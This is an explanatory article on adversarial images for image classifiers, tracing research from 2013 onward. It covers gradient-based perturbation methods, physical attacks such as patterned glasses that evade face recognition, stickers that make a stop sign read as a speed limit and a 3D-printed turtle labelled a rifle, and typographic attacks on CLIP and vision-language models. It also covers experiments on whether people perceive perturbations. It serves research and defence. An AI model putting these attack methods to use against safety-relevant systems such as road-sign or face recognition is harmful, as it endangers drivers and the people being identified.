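# Non-robust features and whether adversarial images exploit cues humans can perceive

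## What adversarial images are, and the first explanations (2013–2017)

An adversarial image is an image altered to make a computer program trained to recognise objects mislabel it. The change is usually small, and most people still recognise what the picture shows. Computer scientists first described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013 and have disagreed about its cause ever since. Some attribute it to a fault in the program, while others argue that the program responds to patterns that do predict what a photograph shows but that people miss. Experiments with human viewers since 2018 suggest that human vision does register some of these patterns.

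### Classifiers, perturbations and their size

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which pass the numbers through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear step, and output one score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities, and researchers report the highest probability as the network's confidence. Training adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels people have given to a large collection of images. Researchers often use MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, whose 2012 competition set has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

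Anyone who knows a classifier's weights can calculate how a small change in each pixel value would change each class's score. The input gradient for a class is the direction in pixel space that raises that class's score fastest. A step along the gradient for a wrong class gives an adversarial perturbation, which is a change, usually small, computed to produce a wrong label.

A limit, written ε, keeps the perturbation small. The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, so with ε = 8, no value on the usual 0–255 scale may change by more than 8. The ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a large change in a few places or a faint one everywhere. Neither limit measures how different the images look to people. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, noted that altering the top left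 pixel by ε has the same ℓ∞ size as altering the whole image by ε, although the two changes look quite different to an observer.

An adversarial image is defined by the mistake it causes, and the alteration doesn't have to be invisible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if it did, an adversarial image for people would be impossible by definition, because a change in how a person classifies an image is a change in what that person perceives. They treat a label as mistaken when it differs from the one people gave to the unaltered image.

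Adversarial training is a defence that trains a network on images perturbed against it, under their original labels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write the quantity to minimise as

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over permitted δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y its label, δ the perturbation and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change that the limit allows, and training then lowers the loss at that point. A network trained in this way is a robust model, and one trained without it is a standard model.

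Fooling images and adversarial patches are related to perturbations. A fooling image looks like static or an abstract pattern to a person, but a network labels it as an object with high confidence. An adversarial patch is visible and confined to one area, such as a sticker that makes a network label the scene around it "toaster".

### Four questions about the viewer

"Can people see it?" hides four questions, and writers often answer one with evidence about another.

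People detect a change if they notice it. Elsayed and colleagues chose a perturbation size of ε = 32 so that viewers could notice the change on a computer screen and still recognise the animal or vegetable underneath. People identify a change if they can name the class it points to, as when someone looks at coloured static and says "starfish". A change can also bias people who could not name that class. In one condition of Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, the image might be an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and viewers could answer only "cat" or "dog". Any lean towards "dog" would be a bias. People rely on a cue if they use it to decide what a thing is, as most people use ears and muzzle to tell a cat from a dog.

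A viewer can have one of these responses without another. Grain across a photograph is easy to detect but doesn't suggest a class to most viewers. A cue may help someone correctly guess which label a machine gave a picture, even if they never use that cue when asked what the picture shows.

### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made adversarial images by taking an image x, choosing a wrong label l, and searching for the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 length that made the network label x + r as l. Every pixel value of x + r had to stay between 0 and 1. Solving this problem exactly is generally infeasible for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for label l, and adjusted the weighting to find the smallest change that still produced label l.

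The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches, though it had classified the originals correctly. The average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255. Random noise was much less effective. When noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, the classifier still got about half of them right, while adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation near 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

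Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network could do so well on new photographs yet fail on images very close to each of them. They guessed that the failures sit in "pockets" that have extremely low probability but are dense, like the rational numbers among the reals. Tanay and Griffin later illustrated the analogy with a rule that sorts numbers by sign but reverses its answer for every rational number. The rule is right on practically any number drawn at random, yet it gives wrong answers for numbers arbitrarily close to each one. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

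Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The bounds range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product of all eight is nearly 800,000. They acknowledged that large bounds allow for instability but don't prove it.

### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks fail because they are too linear, whereas in the pockets idea the cause was their extreme non-linearity.

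A linear classifier computes its score as a single weighted sum, w · x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w · η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε (an ℓ∞ limit), the perturbation that raises the score most moves every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, η = ε sign(w). With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with n even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

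If a colour image has 150,528 inputs, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 2/255 (two steps of the pixel scale), the aligned perturbation moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 11.8. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.03. If the score is the logarithm of the odds for one class over another, the aligned change turns odds of 300 to 1 in favour into more than 400 to 1 against. The random change is equally large at every pixel but shifts the odds by only about 3%. The ratio between the two changes in score is the square root of the number of inputs, here 388. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) derives the same square-root factor for non-linear classifiers if the boundaries between their classes are flat enough.

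Designers of neural networks favour components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected one linear step to be enough to fool a network, and proposed the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the signs, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the image. A step smaller than the precision of an 8-bit image file changed an ImageNet network's label for a panda to "gibbon". On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier reached 99.9%, and a deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the images with an average confidence of 97.6%. That ε is about 64 steps out of 255, which is clearly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each MNIST pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the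 altered digits without difficulty.

Because the method was fast, it also made adversarial training practical. Training on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed digits cut the maxout network's error on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, as expected, because the effects of random signs tend to cancel. After adversarial training, the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

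Tanay and Griffin objected that the ordinary score w · x grows with n just as the change in the score does, so their ratio stays constant. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling each classifier on 99% of the digits took a change of about the same strength per pixel, although the large images had fifty times as many pixels. The test is limited because they made the extra pixels by interpolation, which adds no independent evidence about the digit. It does show that a high pixel count alone is not enough to make a classifier easy to fool.

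They also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial images. In both classes, the left half of the image is random noise, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, and the only way to change its label is to turn the right half from black to white or from white to black, which a person would also call a change of class.

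Researchers disagreed most sharply about what a person can see in the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the weights of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s and judged them "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as related to those digits. Tanay and Griffin saw in the same weights roughly the average 3 minus the average 7. They accepted that perturbations for deep networks on ImageNet look like noise, so they doubted that adversarial images have the same cause in those networks as in linear classifiers.

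### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images without starting from a photograph. The algorithm keeps the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. It then randomly changes one of these images, and the new image replaces the current one in every class where it gets a higher confidence.

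The outcome depended on the image encoding. A direct encoding stores each pixel value separately and produces images that look like television static. An indirect encoding stores a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates. One change to this network can affect many parts of the image, which favours symmetry and repetition. On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that do not look like digits. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though it exceeded 99% for 45 classes. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

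Some of the indirectly encoded images contained features of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues remarked that people would not name the class unprompted but could often see the reason for the label once told it. This was their own reading of the images, which they did not test on viewers. They proposed that a network trained to separate classes needs only the features that distinguish a class and can ignore an object's other features. Removing some of the repeated elements from an image often slightly lowered the network's confidence, which suggested to them that networks learn local features more than the overall structure of objects.

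Goodfellow and colleagues thought the elaborate search was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and it assigned more than 98% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. They attributed the rich structure of the evolved images to the search procedure. This explains the symmetry and repetition well, since the direct encoding did not produce them, but it explains the class-matching colours less well, because the search selected those using the network's scores.

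Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network with an extra class for fooling images and ran the evolution again. Median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7% on ImageNet, but fifteen rounds of retraining did not help on MNIST. The retrained ImageNet network had partly learned to detect the style of the encoding, since it put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had evolved with the same technique into the class for fooling images.

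### Defects and high dimensions

In most explanations from this period, the fault lay either in how training had shaped the model or in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation was of the former kind. Images of a given type fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary can separate the classes correctly on the sheet and still lie very close to the sheet outside it. They showed that a linear boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data hardly vary. The tilt barely reduces accuracy and can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the data. They linked the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, and found that proper regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model's weights small during training) avoided them.

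*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) relates adversarial examples to the gap between the dimension of the sheet on which the data lie and that of the space around it. As the gap grows, more directions lead off the sheet, and a decision boundary that classifies points on the sheet correctly may be wrong in many of those directions.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) goes further by making no assumption about the model. Its data are points on a high-dimensional sphere, and it proves that the share of points a classifier gets wrong limits the average distance from a point to the nearest error. Nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to its equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface starts about a tenth of a radius above the equator. If a classifier's errors fill that cap, a typical point is close to an error even though the classifier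 is right 99% of the time. Any other error set of the same size is at least as close on average. Three trained networks, from a simple quadratic one to an eight-layer one with 29 million parameters, showed a similar relation between error rate and distance.

However, photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats the theorem as a warning about geometry and concludes that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

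Ilyas and colleagues later said this earlier work treated adversarial examples as aberrations, caused either by high dimension or by statistical accidents of the training data. If that is strictly true, a person would find little to perceive in a perturbation, because the pattern would mark a direction in which one model happens to make mistakes and would hold no information about cats or ostriches.

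### Transfer between models

One finding in the 2013 paper is hard to reconcile with this. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Perturbations just strong enough to fool a network from the first half modestly raised the error of a network from the second half, to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The two networks shared no training images, so an accident of one training set could not explain why both failed. Szegedy and colleagues did not explain it.

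Later work found transfer of this kind in many settings:

- Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, crossed five types of classifier on MNIST. The decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the adversarial images, depending on which type of classifier the attack had targeted; for the deep network the range was 0.8% to 38%.
- *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single patterns that fool a network when added to most images, and that also work on other networks.
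- Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that with large networks some wrong label transfers easily, but the particular wrong label chosen by the attacker almost never does, unless the attacker computes the perturbation against several networks at once.
- Fooling images transfer too. Nguyen and colleagues found that AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a network of different design, to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, out of 1,000 possible labels.

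*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the rate ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

The linear explanation accounts for transfer better than the pockets explanation does. If a perturbation's direction is what matters, and networks trained on the same data all come to resemble the same linear classifier, then one direction will fool them all. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with images that fooled a deep maxout network. When a shallow softmax classifier also got an image wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, did so in 54.3% of the cases where it was also wrong. They acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the shared mistakes. They also rejected the idea that adversarial images exploit quirks of individual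 networks that averaging would remove, because an average of twelve networks still had an error rate of 91.1% against perturbations aimed at all twelve.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many adversarial directions two networks share. For each MNIST digit, they looked for mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fool the network. At most 1/α² such directions can each keep a fraction α of the gradient's effect, so a network that errs after 15% of the full effect could have up to 44. They found 44 on average for one network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second. For convolutional networks, which are commonly used for photographs, the figures dropped to 15 and about 2.

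Two more of their experiments help show what the perturbations contain. In the first, they made the perturbation without a model, by shifting each digit along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a deep network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. This perturbation contains only information about the two classes, and people can see it as a faint "ghost" of a digit in some of the altered images, though the correct label stays obvious.

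In the second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues eliminated transfer between two models. They coloured two pixels at the centre of each digit so that the pixels had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. This cue predicts the digit perfectly but has little to do with how people read one. A linear classifier cannot use it and still relied on the strokes. The quadratic classifier did use the cue, and small changes to those two pixels fooled it. Neither model's adversarial images fooled the other model. Both models were fragile, so fragility alone does not produce transfer. Transfer depends on what the models have learned from the data.

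Ilyas and colleagues later explained transfer by patterns of this sort in ordinary photographs, which independently trained models all learn to use. Elsayed and colleagues reasoned instead that if a perturbation made for a convolutional network can also fool a decision tree, it may carry information about the target class, and people might respond to that information too. They noticed that images made to fool networks under harder conditions sometimes started to look like the target. For example, a photograph of a cat, altered so that a network would label it a computer from any angle, had acquired features that looked computer-like to people.

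## Patches and stickers that people see but disregard (2016–2026)

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier through a camera has to change something in the scene rather than set pixel values directly, and the change must survive printing, lighting, camera noise and shifts of angle. Faint perturbations do badly under these conditions. *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 study of face recognition by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, helps explain why. A perturbation spread over a whole face fooled their network in every attempt, though it changed each pixel by only 1.7 steps on average. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 steps per pixel, which would obscure a change that small.

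Visible attacks drop the limit on strength and restrict the area instead. Inside a patch, the pixels can usually take any value that a printer or screen can produce, while the rest of the image stays as it was. The attacker also computes the pattern over many views rather than for a single image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, write the quantity to maximise as

E₍ₓ,ₗ,ₜ₎ [ log P(target class | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

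where p is the patch, x a photograph, l a location in it, t a transformation such as a rotation or a change of scale, and A the operation that transforms the patch and places it in the photograph. The E stands for an average over all these conditions. Because the formula averages the logarithm of the probability, a patch that works perfectly in some places and fails completely in others gets a poor score. The idea comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who named it Expectation over Transformation. They found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change.

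People notice most of these changes immediately, so the attacks depend on viewers finding them unremarkable. Sharif and colleagues wanted alterations that would "seem natural and not representative of an attack" if anyone noticed them.

### Glasses, road signs and a turtle

Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames on glossy paper, at about $0.22 a pair, and stuck them onto real glasses. The frames covered about 6% of the image. The researchers designed each pattern to work across a set of photographs of its wearer, even if the frames shifted or tilted slightly. Three of them then wore the glasses to test them on two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143.

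When a wearer only wanted to avoid recognition, the networks misidentified the wearer in 80% to 100% of the photographs. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. One man passed as the actor John Malkovich in every photograph and as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88%, but another passed as Clive Owen in only 16%. All the photographs were taken in a room without outside windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance and with a neutral expression.

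The 80% figure is for a man whom the smaller network had recognized in every photograph when he wore the normal frames. He was the only person in that network's training set who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to treat glasses of any kind as a sign of him. People who worked with him could see the same glasses but knew that he could take them off. He escaped recognition only with larger frames, which covered 10% of the image.

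Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers were designed to resemble graffiti, which most people expect on street signs and ignore. They described this as hiding the perturbation "in the human psyche". They optimised the perturbation using photographs taken from various distances and angles, as well as artificially altered ones, because simulation alone might miss some physical effects.

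The first network they attacked recognised 17 kinds of American road sign. It labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. Stickers spelling LOVE and HATE worked in 66.67% of the stationary tests. A second network, trained mostly on German signs, gave the wrong speed limit in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the sampled frames.

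With the stickers on the stop sign, the first network still assigned "Stop" a probability of 0.31 from five feet away and 45 degrees to the side, compared with 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45". The stickers had added enough evidence for the wrong class to make it the top prediction, although all the letters of STOP were still visible.

These results apply to classifiers that received a picture of the sign already cropped from the scene. Eykholt and colleagues cropped the pictures by hand, and the success rate against the first network fell to about 70% when they cropped more or less at random. A car also has to find the sign, with an object detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that detectors of the time resisted such signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method had since fooled one. They also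 tried household objects, and a single sticker made a widely used ImageNet network label a microwave as a phone in nine out of ten positions.

Athalye and colleagues recoloured whole objects. They 3D-printed a turtle with a texture computed to produce the label "rifle", and a baseball with one computed to produce "espresso", then photographed each 100 times from many angles. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in only 2. For the baseball, the figures were 59, 31 and 10. The network had recognised both objects every time when they had ordinary colouring. The researchers also tested 10 objects in simulation, each with 20 random target classes, and the network gave the target label in 83.4% of rendered views on average.

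When the classifier did not give the turtle its target label, the most common wrong labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". For the baseball, they were "coffee" and "bakery". The textures therefore raised the scores of groups of related classes. This is only weak evidence that the textures contain information about guns or coffee, because a network computes the scores of related classes from many of the same internal signals.

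### The toaster patch

Brown and colleagues wanted a single patch that would work in any scene. They computed it against five ImageNet networks at once. When they placed a printed copy on a table beside a banana, a network's top label changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. To measure how patch size affected success, they digitally inserted patches of each size at random places in 400 test photographs. As a control, they inserted a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective.

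Brown and colleagues noted that an ImageNet photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so a network must learn to pick out the most salient item. They argued that the patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. They predicted that an object detector, which can report several things in one scene, would label the patch a toaster without changing its labels for the other objects.

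In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) tested this explanation with smaller patches. They reported that the toaster patch had to cover about 10% of an image to succeed in about 90% of conditions. Their own patches measured 42 × 42 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, or about 2% of its area, and did not cover the main object. They computed patches for 14 target classes and put each in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. With pixel values that a screen can display, the network gave the target label in 74.1% of cases, but with at least 90% confidence in only 28.3%. The patches existed only as digital images, and each worked only on the network they had used to compute it.

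They then calculated which pixels would have to change for the network to return to the correct label. If the network had been responding only to the patch, these corrections should have been concentrated there. They added up the corrections in each 42 × 42 window of an image, or took the largest one, and checked whether the top-scoring window overlapped the patch. It overlapped in 0.13% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the method. A randomly placed window would overlap a patch in the corner nearly 3% of the time, so the corrections were concentrated on the patch little or no more than chance would predict.

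Karmon and colleagues concluded that the network often doesn't identify the patch as the source of its mistake. Their test counts against the salience explanation but doesn't refute it, because it shows where a small change would alter the score. A patch can cause a label even if small changes to it barely alter the score, for example when the score is already near its maximum.

### Why some patches look like their target

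Many of Karmon and colleagues' patches contain fur, eyes or beaks, and some look rather like a miniature of the target class. Karmon and colleagues also saw some resemblance to the target class in Brown and colleagues' patches. The stickers on the stop sign, by contrast, are plain black and white blocks that don't suggest a speed limit.

Optimising over many views probably accounts for much of the resemblance. A perturbation computed for one photograph and one position can exploit anything that happens to work there, including how its edge combines with the neighbouring pixels. Karmon and colleagues first made patches of this kind, with pixel values beyond what a screen can display, and 91% of them produced the target label. Moving one by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence. The patches also failed on other photographs unless they were moved along with a border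 of the original picture.

Averaging over photographs and positions removes such coincidences, because a pattern that raises the target's score by accident in one place has no effect or lowers it in another. The patterns that remain must raise the score wherever they appear. A network learns such general responses from photographs of the class, in which eyes and fur appear against many backgrounds. Optimising against several networks should have a similar effect, because it discards patterns that only one of them responds to. Elsayed and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in the cat that had to look like a computer from any angle.

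This is an inference from experiments that differ in several ways at once, and other restrictions can keep a pattern abstract even when it works from many views:

- The turtle's texture had to hold from every side, but Athalye and colleagues penalised changes of colour, so it could not turn into a picture of a rifle.
- The glasses had to fool a network on only one face, and the road-sign stickers on only one sign. Neither pattern had to work against arbitrary backgrounds.
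- Eykholt and colleagues also fixed the outline of the stickers in advance, which left little room for a picture of anything.

A patch's success also depends on its target class. A patch for "baseball" received an average score above 0.9 on most kinds of photograph, while one for "volcano" stayed below 0.5 on every kind. Karmon and colleagues suggested that a small square can contain the local detail that identifies a baseball but not the overall shape of a mountain.

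However, a patch can succeed without looking like its target. Brown and colleagues constrained one of their patches to resemble a tie-dye pattern inside a peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness, although Karmon and colleagues report that it had to cover about 35% of the image. Looking like the target isn't enough either, as the picture of the real toaster showed. The resemblance that people notice in a patch may therefore be only part of what changes the network's score.

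### Written labels

A written word doesn't look like the thing it names, but anyone who can read it knows which class it refers to. Training gave older ImageNet classifiers little reward for learning to read. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, was trained to match images with their texts, using 400 million pairs collected from the internet. To classify a photograph, a user gives CLIP a short caption for each class and picks the one CLIP scores as the best match.

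*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that many single units inside CLIP respond to one idea in several forms. One unit responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider". The model's response to a written name can therefore overlap with its response to the thing itself, which makes the model easy to mislead. When the word "iPod" was written eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5% to the label "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat".

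OpenAI reports in its summary of the work that a unit that responds to piggy banks also responds to the string "$$$", and that activating it made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI compares these typographic attacks with the adversarial patch but notes that they need only pen and paper. The Decoder, a news site, reproduced the best-known example, an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note.

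Part of the mistake may come from the captions CLIP has to choose from. If each caption names a single thing, none describes an apple with a note on it. Users found that better-worded captions greatly reduced the errors, which suggests that CLIP encodes the presence of the note. Brown and colleagues had made a similar point about ImageNet, where one label must describe a whole scene.

People aren't completely immune to misleading words. Goh and colleagues cite a 1935 experiment by the psychologist J. R. Stroop, which found that people take longer to name the colour of ink when it spells the name of a different colour. The delay shows that the word biases them, but they still mostly give the right colour.

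Later models inherited CLIP's weakness to some degree. Several systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP's image-processing component, and *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) gives this as the reason to expect the same errors. The broadest measurement comes from *SCAM* (2025), a collection of photographs of objects with misleading text on or beside them. Each photograph has a version with the text removed and another with the text added digitally, so the loss of accuracy can be traced to the text. Both CLIP-like models and models that answer in sentences lost significant accuracy, and digital text had about the same effect as text in the real scene. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which covers similar attacks on household robots that use CLIP, reports an average drop of 26% across the 99 models tested on SCAM.

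In *SCAM*, models that answer in sentences were less affected by typographic attacks when they were built on a larger language model, even though those models also understood the text better. A model can therefore read the word and still give the right answer about the object, as people do. *Dyslexify* (2025) defends CLIP against typographic attacks by targeting the internal mechanism behind them.

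*SCAM* dates from April 2025, so its average doesn't cover models released since. Work on household robots from May 2026 shows that systems built on CLIP still have the problem. Models can also miss text that people can read. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) describes images with two layers of text, both legible to people, but vision-language models read only one of them.

### A sticker on the object, or evidence of the object

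A person who sees an apple with a note reading "iPod" reads the word as something written on the note, while CLIP uses it as evidence of what the picture shows. Similarly, a viewer may well recognise part of an animal in a corner patch with fur and eyes, but see it as a small picture stuck onto a photograph of something else. In both cases people can identify the cue without using it to name the main object, so their correct answer doesn't show that they missed the cue.

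The stop sign is harder to explain this way. A driver can easily see the stickers but finds nothing in them that suggests "45", and a colleague looking at the patterned glasses is not reminded of John Malkovich. People might disregard evidence for a speed limit if they saw it on a sticker, but they may not see any. If so, they don't need to distinguish the sticker from the sign to avoid the mistake.

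The pattern on the turtle is part of its surface, so people can't dismiss it as something stuck on. They can still recognise the turtle by its shape and treat the colours as odd markings. Someone who answers "turtle" may see nothing of a rifle in the texture, or may see a hint of one and disregard it.

Brown and colleagues suggested that people might take a patch for "a form of art", and Eykholt and colleagues expected people to take their stickers for graffiti, but both groups tested only classifiers. Asking viewers what a picture shows would not reveal whether they see what the classifier responds to, since someone who recognised the toaster in a patch beside a banana would still answer "banana". Experimenters have to ask about the machine's label instead, and later ones had people guess it for Karmon and colleagues' corner patches and Athalye and colleagues' 3D objects.

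## Perturbed images shown to people for a fraction of a second (2018)

Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and asked what was in them. People sometimes get even ordinary photographs wrong at that speed, so a small effect from a perturbation can show up as a change in their error rate.

The time limit was also meant to make human vision work more like the networks in the study, which had only forward connections. In the brain, signals from the eye pass forward through a series of areas, and later areas also send signals back to earlier ones. A very short exposure leaves little time for this feedback.

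### Making the images

Nobody can compute an input gradient for a human brain, so the researchers attacked ten ImageNet networks of six different designs together and relied on the perturbations transferring to people.

Before reaching each network, the images passed through a layer that imitates the blur of the retina. The eye sees fine detail only in about the central 5 degrees of the visual field, and the experiment's pictures were 14.2 degrees wide. The layer uses the viewer's distance from the screen (61 cm) and measurements of macaque vision to estimate the finest detail the eye could make out at each point, and blurs anything finer. The gradient passes through this layer, so the attack gains little from adding fine detail near the edge of a picture, where a viewer could not see it.

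The attack repeats a small step:

Xₙ = clip[ Xₙ₋₁ − α sign(∇J) ]

where X is the image, α the step size (2 on the 0–255 scale) and J the negative logarithm of the probability that the ten networks jointly give to the target class. The clip operation brings back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original. This is the fast gradient sign method in many steps. The researchers enlarged any perturbation that ended below the limit, so that all of them had the same maximum size.

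ImageNet labels such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever" are too specific for most people, so the researchers merged them into six familiar classes in three pairs: dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They removed photographs whose colour or brightness revealed the class, such as those with large green lawns, which nearly always showed a dog.

### The task and its four conditions

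Thirty-eight people took part, though not all of them saw every pair. Each trial began with a cross at the centre of the screen. A picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, limit how long the visual system can keep processing the picture after it disappears. The viewer then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

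The pictures came in four conditions:

- **Clean.** An ordinary photograph of one of the two classes gives the error rate that the short exposure causes by itself.
- **Perturbed.** The photograph has a perturbation of ε = 32 towards the other class in the pair, so that a cat is pushed towards "dog". The researchers kept only images that fooled all ten networks.
- **Flipped.** The researchers turned the same kind of perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. Its strength and texture stay almost the same, so this condition tests whether any pattern of that kind would do equal harm.
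- **False.** The photograph shows something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of ε = 40 towards one of the two classes on offer. Both answers are wrong. A loss of image quality could make the viewer less certain, but it would not favour the target over the other wrong answer.

The perturbed and false conditions compensate for each other's limitations. If people make more mistakes on a perturbed cat, the perturbation may have pushed them towards "dog", or it may only have hidden the cat. Because there are only two buttons, both effects produce the answer "dog". The false condition separates these effects, but it cannot show that a perturbation draws people away from a correct answer, because neither button is correct.

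The false condition may also be biased towards photographs that already resemble the target, because the researchers kept only false images that fooled at least seven of the ten networks. A photograph of a fox, for example, is probably easier to push towards "dog" than towards "cat". Using each photograph in both directions removes this bias, and the paper's example images do show the same photograph pushed both ways.

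The researchers also tested the images on two networks they had left out of the attack, one of them a robust model. These networks gave the target label to between 57% and 89% of the perturbed images, depending on the network and the pair. With flipped perturbations, the figure was at most 1.5%. Both networks shared a design with networks that were attacked, so this was an easier test of transfer than the one on people.

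### Results

In the false condition, people chose the target class significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. It is the study's best evidence that the perturbations contain information about the target class that human vision registers.

In the published reviews of Elsayed and colleagues' paper, one anonymous reviewer suspected that the effect might arise because cats and dogs look alike when seen briefly. Similarity probably does make people easier to sway, but it doesn't explain why they leaned towards the target. The researchers aimed half of the false images at each class, so someone who tended to answer "dog" would match the target only half the time. Another reviewer asked whether people might have pressed the wrong button. The published paper describes labels beside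 the buttons and practice trials with feedback, and random slips would pull the results towards 50% anyway.

When the correct answer was available, average accuracy was significantly lower on perturbed images than on clean ones. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), counts the people affected:

| Pair | People tested | Less accurate on perturbed than on clean images | Less accurate on perturbed than on flipped images |
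|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

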